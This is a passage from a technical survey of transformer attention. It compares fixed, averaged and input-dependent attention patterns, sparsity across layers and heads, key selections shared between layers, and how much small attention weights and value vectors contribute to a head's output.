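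Predicting hidden words should be a stricter test, since BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa were trained to do it. When all heads of the base models used fixed averages, log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 from a starting value of about 2. Hassid and colleagues suspect that these models are so specialized in this task that any change to their design hurts their performance. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, an encoder trained to detect replaced words, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44.

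But ELECTRA started out much worse at the task, at 3.51, so it had less performance to lose. With fixed attention it reached about 3.95, still behind the other models, which were at 3 to 3.5. A small drop would also be expected if better-performing models depend more on input-dependent attention, as they did on the six tasks. The comparison therefore can't show whether the large drops come from specialization or from a real need for that attention.

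### Fixed positions with variable weights

A less drastic test fixes which positions a head can attend to and lets the weights on them vary. Rugina, Dangovski and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Informed Global Sparseness in Attention Mechanisms for Deep Neural Networks*, trained a model normally and averaged each head's attention matrix over the training set. In each layer, they blocked the positions with the lowest average weights, up to a chosen percentage across all heads. They then trained the model again with this mask. The softmax still computed the weights on the remaining positions from the input.

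Their main language model was Transformer-XL, a decoder that also attends to stored vectors from the preceding stretch of text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose only slowly as they blocked more positions:

| Positions blocked | Perplexity | Increase over the unmasked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.16 | – |
| 20% | 24.16 | none |
| 40% | 24.21 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 24.57 | 1.7% |
| 80% | 25.12 | 4.0% |
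| 90% | 26.01 | 7.7% |

The percentages probably include positions that the causal mask had already removed. The method would block these first because their average weight is zero, which would explain why blocking 20% left the perplexity exactly the same. When the stored text is as long as the current text, the causal mask covers a quarter of the matrix, so blocking 90% of all positions means blocking about 87% of the usable ones.

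BERT lost much more on GLUE, a set of language tasks, where its average score fell from 82.06 to 78.43 with half of the positions blocked and to 65.16 with 90% blocked. This may be partly because Rugina and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for only three passes through each task's data, so it had less opportunity to adapt. Text length probably matters too. On question answering, with inputs of up to 384 tokens, BERT's F1 score fell only from 88.63 to 87.32 with 90% blocked. At that length, blocking 90% leaves an average of about 38 keys per row, compared with 13 for the 128 positions used on GLUE.

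Translation provides the clearest evidence of when fixed positions fail. Blocking 80% of the self-attention positions, chosen from the averages, lowered a German-to-English model's BLEU score from 34.94 to 33.81. Blocking the same share at random lowered it to 5.93, so the averages identify useful positions. But blocking 80% of the positions in cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the source sentence, lowered the score to 6.39. The position of the source word that matters for the next output word varies with sentence length and word order, so no fixed set of positions works for every sentence.

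The earlier tests on BERT and RoBERTa removed the smallest attention weights for each input, so the remaining positions could change from text to text. With about 80% of the weights removed and no retraining, those models lost at most 1.3% in performance. On GLUE, BERT lost 13% with a fixed mask of the same nominal size, even after fine-tuning with it. The tasks and the way of counting differ, but the results suggest that BERT performs better with few connections when their positions can vary with the input than when they are fixed.

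### Replacing heads during training and afterwards

Decoders that predict the next token give a more direct test, because their loss can be measured without a probe. Li and colleagues trained a decoder with 124 million parameters and 144 heads on texts of 4,096 tokens. Halfway through training, they averaged each head's attention matrices over 32 texts, replaced the attention matrices of the lowest-variance heads with those averages, and continued training the rest of the model. Compared with an unmodified model, final perplexity was 0.77% higher when a quarter of the heads were replaced and 2.49% higher when half were.

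Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by about 0.7% when done at any point between 25% and 60% of training, but by 8.2% when done after training had ended. The larger increase shows how much the finished model relies on variation in those heads. After an earlier replacement, the model can learn to do without that variation during the rest of training, so the smaller increase doesn't show that the original model wasn't using it.

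Replacing some of a trained model's heads can lower its accuracy only slightly, even without further training. When Li and colleagues replaced 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B, its accuracy on five tasks fell by an average of 0.37 percentage points. Replacing 20% or 30% lowered accuracy further.

The replaced patterns depend almost entirely on position. In place of the full average matrix, Li and colleagues could use a compact version with one number for each key position and one for each distance:

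$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{\alpha(j)+\rho(i-j)}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{\alpha(k)+\rho(i-k)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ can represent a sink at the first token and $\rho$ a preference for nearby tokens. Using this version instead of the full average changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%. However, the method skips heads that the formula fits badly, so this result does not show that every head's average has this form.

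A head with low variance may simply be one that contributes little or spreads its attention widely. The selected heads were in fact more diffuse than other heads in the same layers, and they gave only 19% of their attention to the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the others. The controls show that low variance is not just another name for unimportance. With half of the heads affected, perplexity rose by:

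- 2.50% when the low-variance heads kept a fixed average pattern.
- 3.03% when Li and colleagues deleted those heads altogether.
- 3.63% when they gave average patterns to randomly chosen heads, with the same number per layer.

The fixed patterns thus helped somewhat, but after further training the model could do almost as well without the heads. When only a quarter of the heads were replaced, even random positional patterns did nearly as well as the averages. A small loss at that level is therefore better evidence that the model adapts easily than that the average describes each head accurately.

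### Averaging by token instead of position

The averages described so far show which positions a head attends to, regardless of the words there. Adler and colleagues instead replaced each head's output with a prediction they call a mean field, which uses the average attention between pairs of tokens and ignores word order. Unlike PAPA, it also replaces the value vectors with each token's average value.

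Early in training, as the previous section described, this substitution barely hurt the three Pythia models' performance. The models were learning, since their loss fell by more than 3 nats in that time (one nat multiplies perplexity by $e$, about 2.7), but hardly through attention. Their attention was still nearly as even as in an untrained network, so it is unsurprising that a crude average could replace it.

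The gap in loss opened shortly before induction heads began to form and widened as they formed. In the smallest model, the heads that deviated most from the prediction also tended to behave most like induction heads. The rank correlation peaked at 0.71 during this period and was not significant before step 512.

At the latest checkpoints that Adler and colleagues compared, including those of a model from another family, OLMo-2, the gap had grown to about 2.5 to 2.8 nats:

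| Model | Loss with its own attention | Loss with the substitution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.85 | 5.3 | 2.49 |
| Pythia-12B | 2.65 | 5.5 | 2.81 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.41 | 5.1 | 2.66 |

A gap of this size means perplexity is 12 to 17 times as high. The larger and better Pythia model again gets worse by more, and after the replacement it is no better than the smaller one, much as with the two RoBERTa models. The figures may understate the effect of replacing attention everywhere, because the substitution applied only when the query was one of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, as it is at about 65% of positions.

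Part of the gap comes from the value vectors, which also lose their information about the context, rather than from the attention weights. On ordinary text, Adler and colleagues attribute about 60% of the deviation in the heads' outputs to the weights and 40% to the values, in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They did not divide the loss in this way.

Their ranking of individual heads covers GPT-2 small. The 20 heads with the largest deviation, out of 144, include:

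- Five positional heads, which pass on information about where a token stands in the text.
- Three induction heads.
- Five "name movers", which help to complete a sentence with the right one of two names.
- Four heads that appear to carry the topic or a phrase's content from one token to another.

The remaining three have no clear function. Heads that attend to the previous token and heads that detect repeated tokens are near the bottom of the ranking. The ranking averages a head's outputs over many texts before comparing them with the prediction, so errors in single texts cancel out. For a previous-token head these errors are large, because the prediction spreads attention over all the words in the text. The head's low position therefore does not show that token averages can replace it.

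### Position, tokens and context

The two kinds of average preserve different parts of a head's behaviour. Three typical heads illustrate this:

| What the head attends to | Average by position | Average by token |
|---|---|---|
| The previous token | Preserves the pattern | Loses it |
| Commas, wherever they are | Blurs it over many positions | Largely preserves it |
| The token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one | Loses it | Loses it |

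PAPA keeps positional dependence and the mean-field substitution keeps token dependence, but neither keeps context dependence. The large mean-field gap therefore comes partly from ignoring word order, not only from losing context dependence. A simple control suggests that the word-order part is large. On 60 passages of ordinary text, the substitution raised GPT-2's loss by 2.36 nats, while shuffling the earlier tokens raised it by 2.53.

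How much a model relies on input-dependent attention depends heavily on the text as well as on the model. When the next token could be predicted only by continuing a repeated random sequence, the mean-field substitution raised GPT-2's loss by 9.19 nats. On random tokens without repetition, where the context did not help predict the next token, the loss did not rise.

A cleaner separation comes from models that never had the missing kind of dependence. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained decoders with 500 million parameters from scratch. In some, the queries and keys came from a fixed text or from fixed random vectors, so the attention matrices were the same for every input. In another, the queries and keys came from the input's tokens before any layer had processed them, so attention could depend on the tokens themselves but not on their context. LAMBADA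 tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which usually requires the whole passage:

| Attention in all layers | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Token-dependent only | 79.9 | 3.3% |
| Fixed, from one text | 79.1 | 1.4% |
| Fixed, from random vectors | 84.8 | 1.3% |
| None, each token processed separately | 993.5 | 0% |

Fixed patterns lower perplexity from nearly 1,000 to about 80. Letting attention depend on the tokens alone adds almost nothing, but letting it depend on context halves the remaining perplexity and accounts for nearly all of the accuracy on LAMBADA. On seven easier language tasks, the models with fixed attention averaged 48 to 50%, compared with 51.9% for standard attention and 39.9% for guessing. PAPA's losses on classification were also modest compared with the large losses in next-token prediction.

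Not every layer needs context-dependent attention. With standard attention in every second layer and fixed attention in the others, perplexity was 38.5 or 39.3, close to the standard model's, and LAMBADA accuracy was 20 to 22%. This agrees with the finding that encoders can do without input-dependent attention in half of their heads. Xue and colleagues also tried standard attention in the last layer only, with random fixed patterns in all the others. Overall performance remained comparable to the standard model's, but LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero.

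## Do sparsity and patterns hold across layers and heads?

Layers differ in how concentrated their attention is and how much it depends on the context. Heads within a layer differ too, so one sparsity figure for a whole model may describe few of its heads. Some of these differences persist across texts, even when the keys with large weights change.

### From the first layer to the last

In *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers*, Ji and colleagues also reported by layer how many keys hold half of a row's attention. In RoBERTa's first layer, seven of the 12 heads needed more than ten keys on average. The number fell in deeper layers and rose again in the last two. Ramsauer and colleagues' counts for BERT, which use a stricter 90% target, fit this pattern.

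Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STS*, report a similar profile for Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer decoder, using a different measure. For each layer, they found the largest share of attention weights they could remove before the model's perplexity rose by 0.01.

| Part of the model | RoBERTa: keys that hold half the attention | Llama-3.1-8B: weights the model can do without |
|---|---|---|
| First layers | More than ten in seven of 12 heads (layer 1) | 5–10% (layers 1 and 2) |
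| Middle layers | Fewer | 85–95% (layers 3 to 28) |
| Last layers | Rising again (layers 11 and 12) | About 70% (the last few) |

The count for RoBERTa describes only the weights, while the percentage for Llama also reflects how the rest of the model uses a layer's output. A layer that contributes little can lose most of its weights even if its attention is spread out, whereas an error in the first layer passes through every later layer. Nguyen and Nguyen's direct measurement of coverage agrees with the percentage, at least for Llama's first layer.

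Yu and colleagues suggest that the first layers gather basic features from many nearby tokens. They also link these layers' low sparsity to attention sinks, but this is less convincing because a sink concentrates a row's attention, which should make the remaining weights easier to remove. Moreover, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxyAttn* that the sinks' share of attention in this model grows with depth.

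The low sparsity of the last layers may matter less in practice. *Kascade* (2025), which proposes reusing one layer's selected keys in later layers, reports that a model's score still matched that of full attention when every layer except the first used only the 5% of keys with the largest weights. The two results are compatible because a benchmark score can easily stay the same when perplexity rises by more than 0.01.

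Some models lack this smooth profile. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, the sinks' share of attention was more than twice as large in layer 2 (counting from 0) as in layers 0 and 13. An early layer could therefore look much more concentrated than a middle one when measured on whole rows. Models such as gpt-oss-20b combine layers that see only nearby tokens with layers that see the whole text, so the number of keys in use has to jump between the two kinds of layer.

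RoBERTa and BERT also differ in how much the rows within a head vary. Ji and colleagues measured the point where each row's cumulative histogram of weights reaches one half, then took the standard deviation of that point across the head's rows. In RoBERTa, this variation generally increased with depth before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on question answering, but not after fine-tuning on sentiment analysis. In BERT, it rarely increased. A head's average therefore describes its rows less well in RoBERTa's later layers than in its early ones, though this depends partly on the fine-tuning task.

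### Which keys, and how many, within one layer

To compare heads in the same layer, Wang and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on texts of about 8,000 tokens, each with one hidden piece of information to retrieve. For each pair of heads, they took the 1,024 keys with the largest weights in one head and added up the other head's attention to those keys. A head with perfectly even attention would score about 13%, since 1,024 keys are roughly an eighth of the text. The scores were very high in most layers, but not in the first, where attention is so spread out that no set of 1,024 keys receives much of it.

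The heads differed mainly in how many keys they spread their attention over. When Wang and colleagues ranked the keys by their average weight over all heads, every head put a lot of weight on the top keys. Some heads put little weight on the rest, while others still put considerable weight on keys far down the list.

Two heads can score high even if they rank the keys differently. If one head puts nearly all of its attention on five keys, another head's selection covers that attention as long as the five are among its 1,024 keys. Shared sinks also raise the scores, but the overlap was still substantial when Wang and colleagues removed the sinks and rescaled the remaining attention. They did not also remove the most recent tokens. Many heads attend to nearby tokens regardless of the text, so part of the remaining overlap could come from position.

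In a more practical test, Wang and colleagues used one ranking for all 32 heads in a layer. They averaged the heads' queries and keys into one "proxy" head and ranked blocks of keys by its attention weights. The number of blocks each real head received depended on how many it needed to cover 90 or 95% of the attention from the last block of queries. The model used this method to read the prompt and full attention to write its answer. On RULER, it averaged 90.2 while skipping 69% of the attention computation and 89.4 while skipping 80%, compared with 89.5 for full attention. Giving every head the same number of blocks worked worse as the share skipped increased, which confirms that the heads differ in how many keys they need.

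One ranking did not work equally well for other models. Llama-3.1-70B, with 64 heads per layer, scored 62.2 with a single proxy on inputs of 128,000 tokens, compared with 65.0 for full attention. Qwen2.5-7B needed about four proxies. In grouped-query attention, which many current models use, several heads share one set of keys and values and differ only in their queries. Qwen2.5-7B has four such groups of seven heads, which matches the number of proxies it needed.

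Chen describes the same division in another Qwen model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In *VSPrefill*'s attention maps, heads in the same group have very similar patterns, but the patterns differ clearly between groups and layers. The maps are only examples, and the paper doesn't measure their similarity. The finding is plausible, though, because heads in a group share keys, and a key vector that matches a wide range of queries will attract attention in every head that uses it. Heads in different groups have different keys, so any agreement between them has to come from training. Llama-3.1-8B seems to have more of this agreement than the two Qwen models.

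### What stays fixed about a head

Two heads can resemble each other on every text even if both their patterns change completely from one text to the next. For example, two heads that attend to the nearest comma always have similar matrices, although the comma's position varies. In *On Attention Redundancy*, Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied whether heads in BERT stay similar across inputs. They measured the distance between every pair of the model's 144 heads on up to 1,000 inputs from each of eight GLUE tasks, using seven distance measures.

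Heads in the same layer or in neighbouring layers were the most alike. With the four measures that compare single rows, the heads formed three clusters: the first four layers, the middle six and the last two. This arrangement hardly depended on the task, and even sequences of random tokens produced a similar one. Fine-tuning the model to judge whether sentences are grammatical changed the distances between heads by an average of only 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

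Bian and colleagues suspect that attention heads still resemble one another on random text because of BERT's classifier and separator tokens, which are common attention sinks present in every input. Heads that attend by position would also keep their resemblance. The result is therefore weaker evidence about heads whose attention depends on meaning. Repeating the comparison without the special tokens would show how much of the resemblance they explain.

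Bian and colleagues grouped the heads by their behaviour on random tokens, kept one head from each group and then fine-tuned the reduced model. On four of the eight tasks, they could remove 85% of the heads, leaving 22, and lose less than 5% of the original performance. On two others, they could remove at most about 75%. The remaining heads may have taken over other functions during fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that the removed heads were duplicates in the original model.

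If a head's general behaviour is stable, it may be possible to read it from the learned weights before the model processes any text. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Autonomy-of-Heads*. They first measured how far back each head of Qwen2.5-7B attends on average. Which heads were short-range and which were long-range remained largely the same from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. The distances cannot all stay constant, because for the last query, a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens looks back an average of 2,000 tokens in the shorter text and 50,000 in the longer one.

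They then related this range to the matrix that compares queries with keys. Leaving aside scaling and the encoding of position, the logit between a query token with vector $x_i$ and a key token with vector $x_j$ is

$$x_j^{\top}M_h\,x_i,\qquad M_h=W_K^{\top}W_Q$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's learned query and key matrices. The singular values of $M_h$, written $\sigma_k$, give the strengths of the different directions along which the head matches queries to keys. Their effective rank is

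$$r_h=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Effective rank applies the formula for the effective number of keys to singular values instead of attention weights. Three equal singular values give 3, while values of 8, 1 and 1 give 1.9. In Qwen2.5-7B, heads with a low effective rank tended to attend to tokens further back.

To test whether this ranking matters, Yang and colleagues restricted half of the heads in each layer to the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens. The others could still attend to the whole text. Heads that share keys always received the same treatment. The average LongBench scores were:

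| Heads that keep the whole text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48.65 | 39.10 |
| Half, lowest effective rank | 47.55 | 38.78 |
| Half, chosen at random | 30.89 | 29.53 |
| Half, highest effective rank | 23.31 | 21.45 |

Choosing heads by effective rank nearly preserves the full score, and reversing the choice does worse than choosing at random. So the learned weights alone contain a good deal of information about which heads need distant tokens. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues hid a passkey in texts of 32,000 tokens. Retrieval collapsed quickly when they restricted the low-rank heads first, but barely declined when they started with the high-rank ones.

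It is less clear why the effective rank works. Yang and colleagues argue that retrieval heads rely on a few dominant matching directions. However, the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares) is also low when a few directions dominate, and choosing heads by it gave Llama-3.1-8B a score of only 32.46, close to that of random choice. The weaker directions are probably important too, since they affect the effective rank much more than the stable rank.

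A head's type does not determine which keys it will use. The low-rank heads in this experiment kept access to the whole text because the relevant tokens could be anywhere. Yu and colleagues' method for Llama-3.1-8B shows this more clearly. They paired each of the model's heads with the head of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B whose highest-weight keys overlapped most with its own on 100 text samples. They kept this pairing for all later inputs, but the small model selected new keys for each text. With only 256 keys out of 10,000 tokens, the large model still retrieved a hidden passkey more than 98% of the time. The correspondence between heads therefore carried over to new texts, even though the keys they used changed. Both models belong to the same family, which makes such a correspondence more likely.

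### Do neighbouring layers select the same keys?

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, used in models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, adds a small scoring network called an indexer to each layer. For every query, the indexer selects 2,048 earlier tokens, and all heads in the layer attend only to those. The indexer is trained to match the layer's attention summed over its heads, so its selections describe the layer as a whole and can hide differences between heads. On very long texts, scoring all the tokens becomes the largest part of the layer's computation, so researchers have examined whether several layers can share one layer's selection.

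In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the top keys of adjacent layers in a model with full attention, before any training for shared selections. On texts of 8,192 tokens, adjacent layers shared 57.4% of their top keys. Random selections would overlap by about 29% if each layer selected 2,048 keys, as elsewhere in the paper. One layer's selection still covered 93.2% of the next layer's attention, because the keys that only one of the two layers selected had small weights.

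Much of that coverage doesn't require the layers to select the same tokens based on content. In the same model, the first tokens and a window of recent ones held about 83% of the attention on average. Selecting that fixed set of positions would cover that share in any layer. The baseline for Zan and colleagues' 93.2% is therefore 83%, although the selected sets were probably larger than the fixed one.

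*Kascade* reports even higher figures, but on a more lenient measure. For most pairs of nearby layers, one layer's top 256 keys captured more than 98% of the attention that the other layer's own top 256 would have captured. This measure leaves out the attention that neither selection covers.

In Qwen3-4B, *Prism Attention* (2026) found that when one layer's top keys were missing from another layer's top 128, most of them were in a somewhat larger set of candidates from that other layer. This suggests that many keys change rank between layers but stay near the top, although a larger set would also include more keys by chance.

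DeepSeek-V2-Lite is a partial exception. *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) compared the top 2,048 keys of its 27 layers on books cut to 32,000 tokens. Neighbouring layers in the lower half shared the most keys, while the upper layers shared few with any other layer. The paper measured this by Jaccard overlap, the number of shared keys divided by the number of distinct keys across the two sets. This gives lower values than the share of common keys, so the LongCat figure of 57.4% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.40.

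Average overlap can also be high when the one key that matters is missing. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, blocking a passcode from the selections of layers 7, 10, 12, 19 and 21 reduced the share of correctly copied tokens from 100% to 34.7%, and the model retrieved none of the eight passcodes in full. Blocking it from layers 1, 3, 5, 13 and 23 had no effect, even though layer 13 is next to layer 12.

Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IndexCache*, provide the best evidence on how much of the usable similarity comes from training. They worked with a model of 30 billion parameters and 47 layers that already had an indexer in every layer. Adjacent layers selected 70 to 100% of the same tokens, even though each indexer had learned only from its own layer. Bai and colleagues then removed some of the indexers and let those layers reuse the latest available selection. They chose the remaining indexers either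 at regular intervals or by a search for the layers whose removal raised the model's error least. These are the average scores on five long-text benchmarks:

| Indexers that remain | No further training | Training with shared selections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.2 | 51.0 (no sharing) |
| Every second layer | 47.4 | 51.6 |
| Half, chosen by search | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| Every fourth layer | 43.0 | 50.6 |
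| A quarter, chosen by search | 49.9 | – |
| Every eighth layer | 35.3 | – |
| An eighth, chosen by search | 46.1 | – |

A quarter of the selections were thus nearly enough without any training for sharing, if they came from the right layers. Sharing at regular intervals worked poorly before training, but training removed almost all of the loss. The same search also worked on GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. Keeping the quarter of the indexers chosen by the search gave a score of 78.0, compared with 78.4 for keeping all of them and 72.7 for keeping every fourth one.

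During this training, each remaining indexer learns to imitate all the layers that use its selection. Bai and colleagues prove that this has the same effect on the indexer as imitating the average of those layers' attention,

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{j=0}^{m}p^{(\ell+j)}$$

where $p^{(\ell)}$ is the attention distribution of the indexer's own layer and the other $m$ distributions belong to the layers that reuse its keys. When the indexers imitated only their own layers, the score with every second indexer was 49.8, compared with 51.6 for the shared objective. Even 49.8 is better than the 47.4 without further training, which suggests that the rest of the model adapts to the keys it receives. An improvement in the score therefore doesn't have to mean that the layers' own preferences became more similar.

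The number of layers that can share a selection differs between models. Zan and colleagues found no measurable loss when pairs of layers shared a selection after training, but they found a loss on long texts when groups of four did. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), GLM-5.2 uses one indexer for every four sparse-attention layers.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Index Once*, went furthest, using one selection of tokens for 16 layers. In their four-billion-parameter model, the upper 16 layers all read the same stored keys and values. The team trained a single indexer to match the attention averaged over all the heads in these layers, first with the rest of the model frozen and then together with it. At the full budget of 2,048 tokens, the indexer's selections covered 76% of the attention on books, 81% on scientific papers and 84% on code.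 On all three, the model's loss was within 0.006 of the loss with full attention.

This similarity is partly a result of the design. The 16 layers share keys and differ only in their queries, much like heads in one key-value group, whereas ordinary layers each compute their own keys. Sun and colleagues also trained the model with the shared selection, so its performance does not show that 16 layers of an ordinary model would choose the same keys.

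## When do near-zero weights still matter?

Near-zero weights can matter when there are many of them. For example, 2,000 keys with a weight of 0.0001 each receive a fifth of a row's attention in total. The effect of removing them on the head's output depends on this total and on how their value vectors differ from those of the other keys.

### What removing the small weights does to the output

Suppose we keep some of a row's keys and drop the rest, which have a tail mass of $d$. Let $\bar v_{\text{kept}}$ and $\bar v_{\text{dropped}}$ be the attention-weighted average values of the two groups. The head's original output is

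$$O=(1-d)\,\bar v_{\text{kept}}+d\,\bar v_{\text{dropped}}$$

If we rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1, the new output is simply $\bar v_{\text{kept}}$. The change is therefore

$$\bar v_{\text{kept}}-O=d\,\big(\bar v_{\text{kept}}-\bar v_{\text{dropped}}\big)$$

The tail mass $d$ alone measures how much the weights change, but the effect on the output also depends on the value vectors. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) proves that $d$ equals the total variation distance between the old and new weights, which is half the sum of their absolute differences.

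Take a row with 2,000 keys at 0.0001 each and four keys at 0.2 each, so that $d=0.2$. If the four large keys have an average value of (10, 0), dropping the small ones has these effects:

| Average value of the 2,000 small keys | Original output | Output without them | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (8, 0) | (10, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 10) | (8, 2) | (10, 0) | 2.8 |
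| (−10, 0) | (6, 0) | (10, 0) | 4 |

The tail matters only when it holds a good share of the attention and its average value differs from that of the kept keys. In the second row of the table, the small keys' values cancel one another, so dropping them leaves the output's direction unchanged. Rescaling the remaining weights makes the output 25% too long, and without rescaling it would have been exactly right. Cancellation therefore helps most when a method leaves the remaining weights as they are.

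The dropped weights can carry most of a head's output, even if their sum is small, when one of the kept keys is an attention sink. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.95 and a value vector near zero. Keeping only the sink gives 95% coverage but removes almost the entire output. In *The Sparse Frontier*, Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025) suspect that sinks explain why FlexPrefill, which selects keys until it reaches a coverage target, did no better than a method that gives every head the same budget. The sinks probably helped FlexPrefill reach its target before it had selected enough informative keys.

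The share of attention lost by keeping a fixed number of keys also varies greatly between queries. In one example from *Full Attention Strikes Back*, a retrieval head processing the word "Galápagos" attended to many related words earlier in the text. The 4,000 largest weights held about 75% of its attention, and it took about 8,000 to reach 90%. When the query asked for a sentence hidden in a long text, two tokens held 96.6% of the attention.

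### Reading weights together with values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that studies of attention should include the values, at a time when most looked only at the weights. They multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector, measured after the head's output matrix had transformed it. They then compared this product with the weight alone in BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages.

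The separator, the classifier token and punctuation receive large weights, but their vectors are short, so they add little to the output. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning that its vector tended to be shorter where its weight was larger. The correlation was −0.34 for the classifier token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the earlier suggestion that attention to the separator is a way of doing nothing.

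In BERT, common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its average weight. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words mainly through their shorter vectors, which a count of small weights would not detect.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on a German-to-English translation model, using attention to guess which source word each translated word came from. The guesses agreed better with human annotations when the measure included vector length.

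Vector length can change the ranking of keys with similar weights, but it cannot make extremely small weights important. In BERT, the standard deviation of vector lengths within a head was, on average, 22% of the head's mean length. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. *KVCompose* (2025) reports differences of up to nearly 100 times in newer models. With a difference that large, a key with a weight of 0.001 can contribute about as much as one with a weight of 0.1. A weight of $10^{-8}$, common in BERT's sparsest heads, would still be negligible.

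More recent work on shrinking a model's store of keys and values confirms that attention weights alone don't fully show how much a token matters. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) found that in Mistral-7B, weights and transformed values ranked tokens differently, and that the values spanned a wider range of sizes in deeper layers.

Length is not quite the right quantity either. If a single key has weight $p$ and value $v$, removing it and rescaling the other weights changes the output by

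$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,(O-v)$$

as *DropKV* (2026) derives. A key with a long value can therefore be dispensable if its value is close to the output that the head produces anyway. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) and *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) both conclude that a key matters when it has enough weight and its value differs from the output.

The distinction matters most for sinks. A sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero scores zero on Kobayashi and colleagues' measure. But removing the sink makes the other weights grow tenfold, so the formula gives a change of nine times the original output.

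### When coverage and performance come apart

Two selections can cover nearly the same attention even if they contain many different keys. Zan and colleagues examined this in LongCat-Flash-Lite with a prompt of about 6,000 tokens. It contained 78 nearly identical lines, one of which held the code that the question asked for. For each token of the question, the model selected 2,048 keys: the first 16 tokens, the latest 1,024 and the rest chosen by the indexer. Zan and colleagues compared this selection with the 2,048 keys that had the largest weights under full attention:

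| Layer | Overlap with the true top 2,048 | Share of full attention covered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.640 | 0.970 |
| 13 | 0.665 | 0.980 |
| 26 | 0.621 | 0.949 |
| 27 | 0.562 | 0.979 |

Between a third and almost half of the true top keys were missing from the selection, but they held little attention. Layer 27 had the lowest overlap and nearly the highest coverage. The selection was still far from random, since a random third of the text would have had an overlap of about 0.34. In layer 26, the selection included on average 58% of the tokens in the line with the answer, compared with 22% across all lines. These figures come from a single prompt and are averaged over heads, so some heads may have lost much more of their attention.

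High coverage doesn't guarantee good performance, because the few percent left out may include the answer. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, one layer's top 2,048 keys cover 93.2% of the next layer's attention in texts of 8,192 tokens. But when Zan and colleagues let pairs of layers share a selection without training the indexers for it, the model found the right line in a 128,000-token text only 70% of the time, compared with 96% with that training. Coverage was probably below 93.2% in the longer text, though, because it had 16 times as many tokens.

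The same failure may not show up in prediction loss. A model trained with each group of four layers sharing a selection had a training loss within 0.002 of the full-attention model's, but its retrieval accuracy at 128,000 tokens was only 82%. Zan and colleagues point out that the training data contained many short texts, where the selection hardly matters.

*Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar test with all the model's parameters frozen. The nearest tokens and the sinks alone held a substantial share of the attention, but the model retrieved poorly when only these were kept. It also needed the relevant distant tokens, even if they added little to coverage.

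Lower coverage can even go with better performance. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SAS*, compared two ways of training a selector, a small network that chooses which blocks of 64 tokens the model may attend to. One selector learned to imitate the full attention of its own layer. The other, SAS, learned directly from the error in predicting the next token. Both had the same design, and the language model itself stayed frozen. The table shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

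| Model and test | Tokens attended to | Full attention | Imitating selector | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 1,024 | 56.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA-Diamond | 1,024 | 65.3 | 45.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 2,048 | 71.3 | 55.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 4,096 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 4,096 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 71.7 |

SAS did much better than the imitating selector with small budgets, although it covered less attention in almost every layer. It still covered less when Li and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, the two selectors performed similarly, so coverage matters less as a criterion when there is room for most of the useful blocks.

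SAS may score better because its layers can select different blocks. Full attention may favour the same blocks in adjacent layers, so selectors that imitate it would use their limited selections on the same blocks. Li and colleagues combined the blocks selected in all layers and found that SAS recovered more of the blocks that full attention used in at least one layer. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the wider selection caused the better scores.

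The training signal offers another explanation. If $g_m$ is the score of block $m$ and $\mathcal L$ is the prediction loss, the signal for that score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial g_m}=\frac{1}{g_m}\sum_{i\in m}p_i\,(\nabla_O\mathcal L)^{\top}(v_i-O)$$

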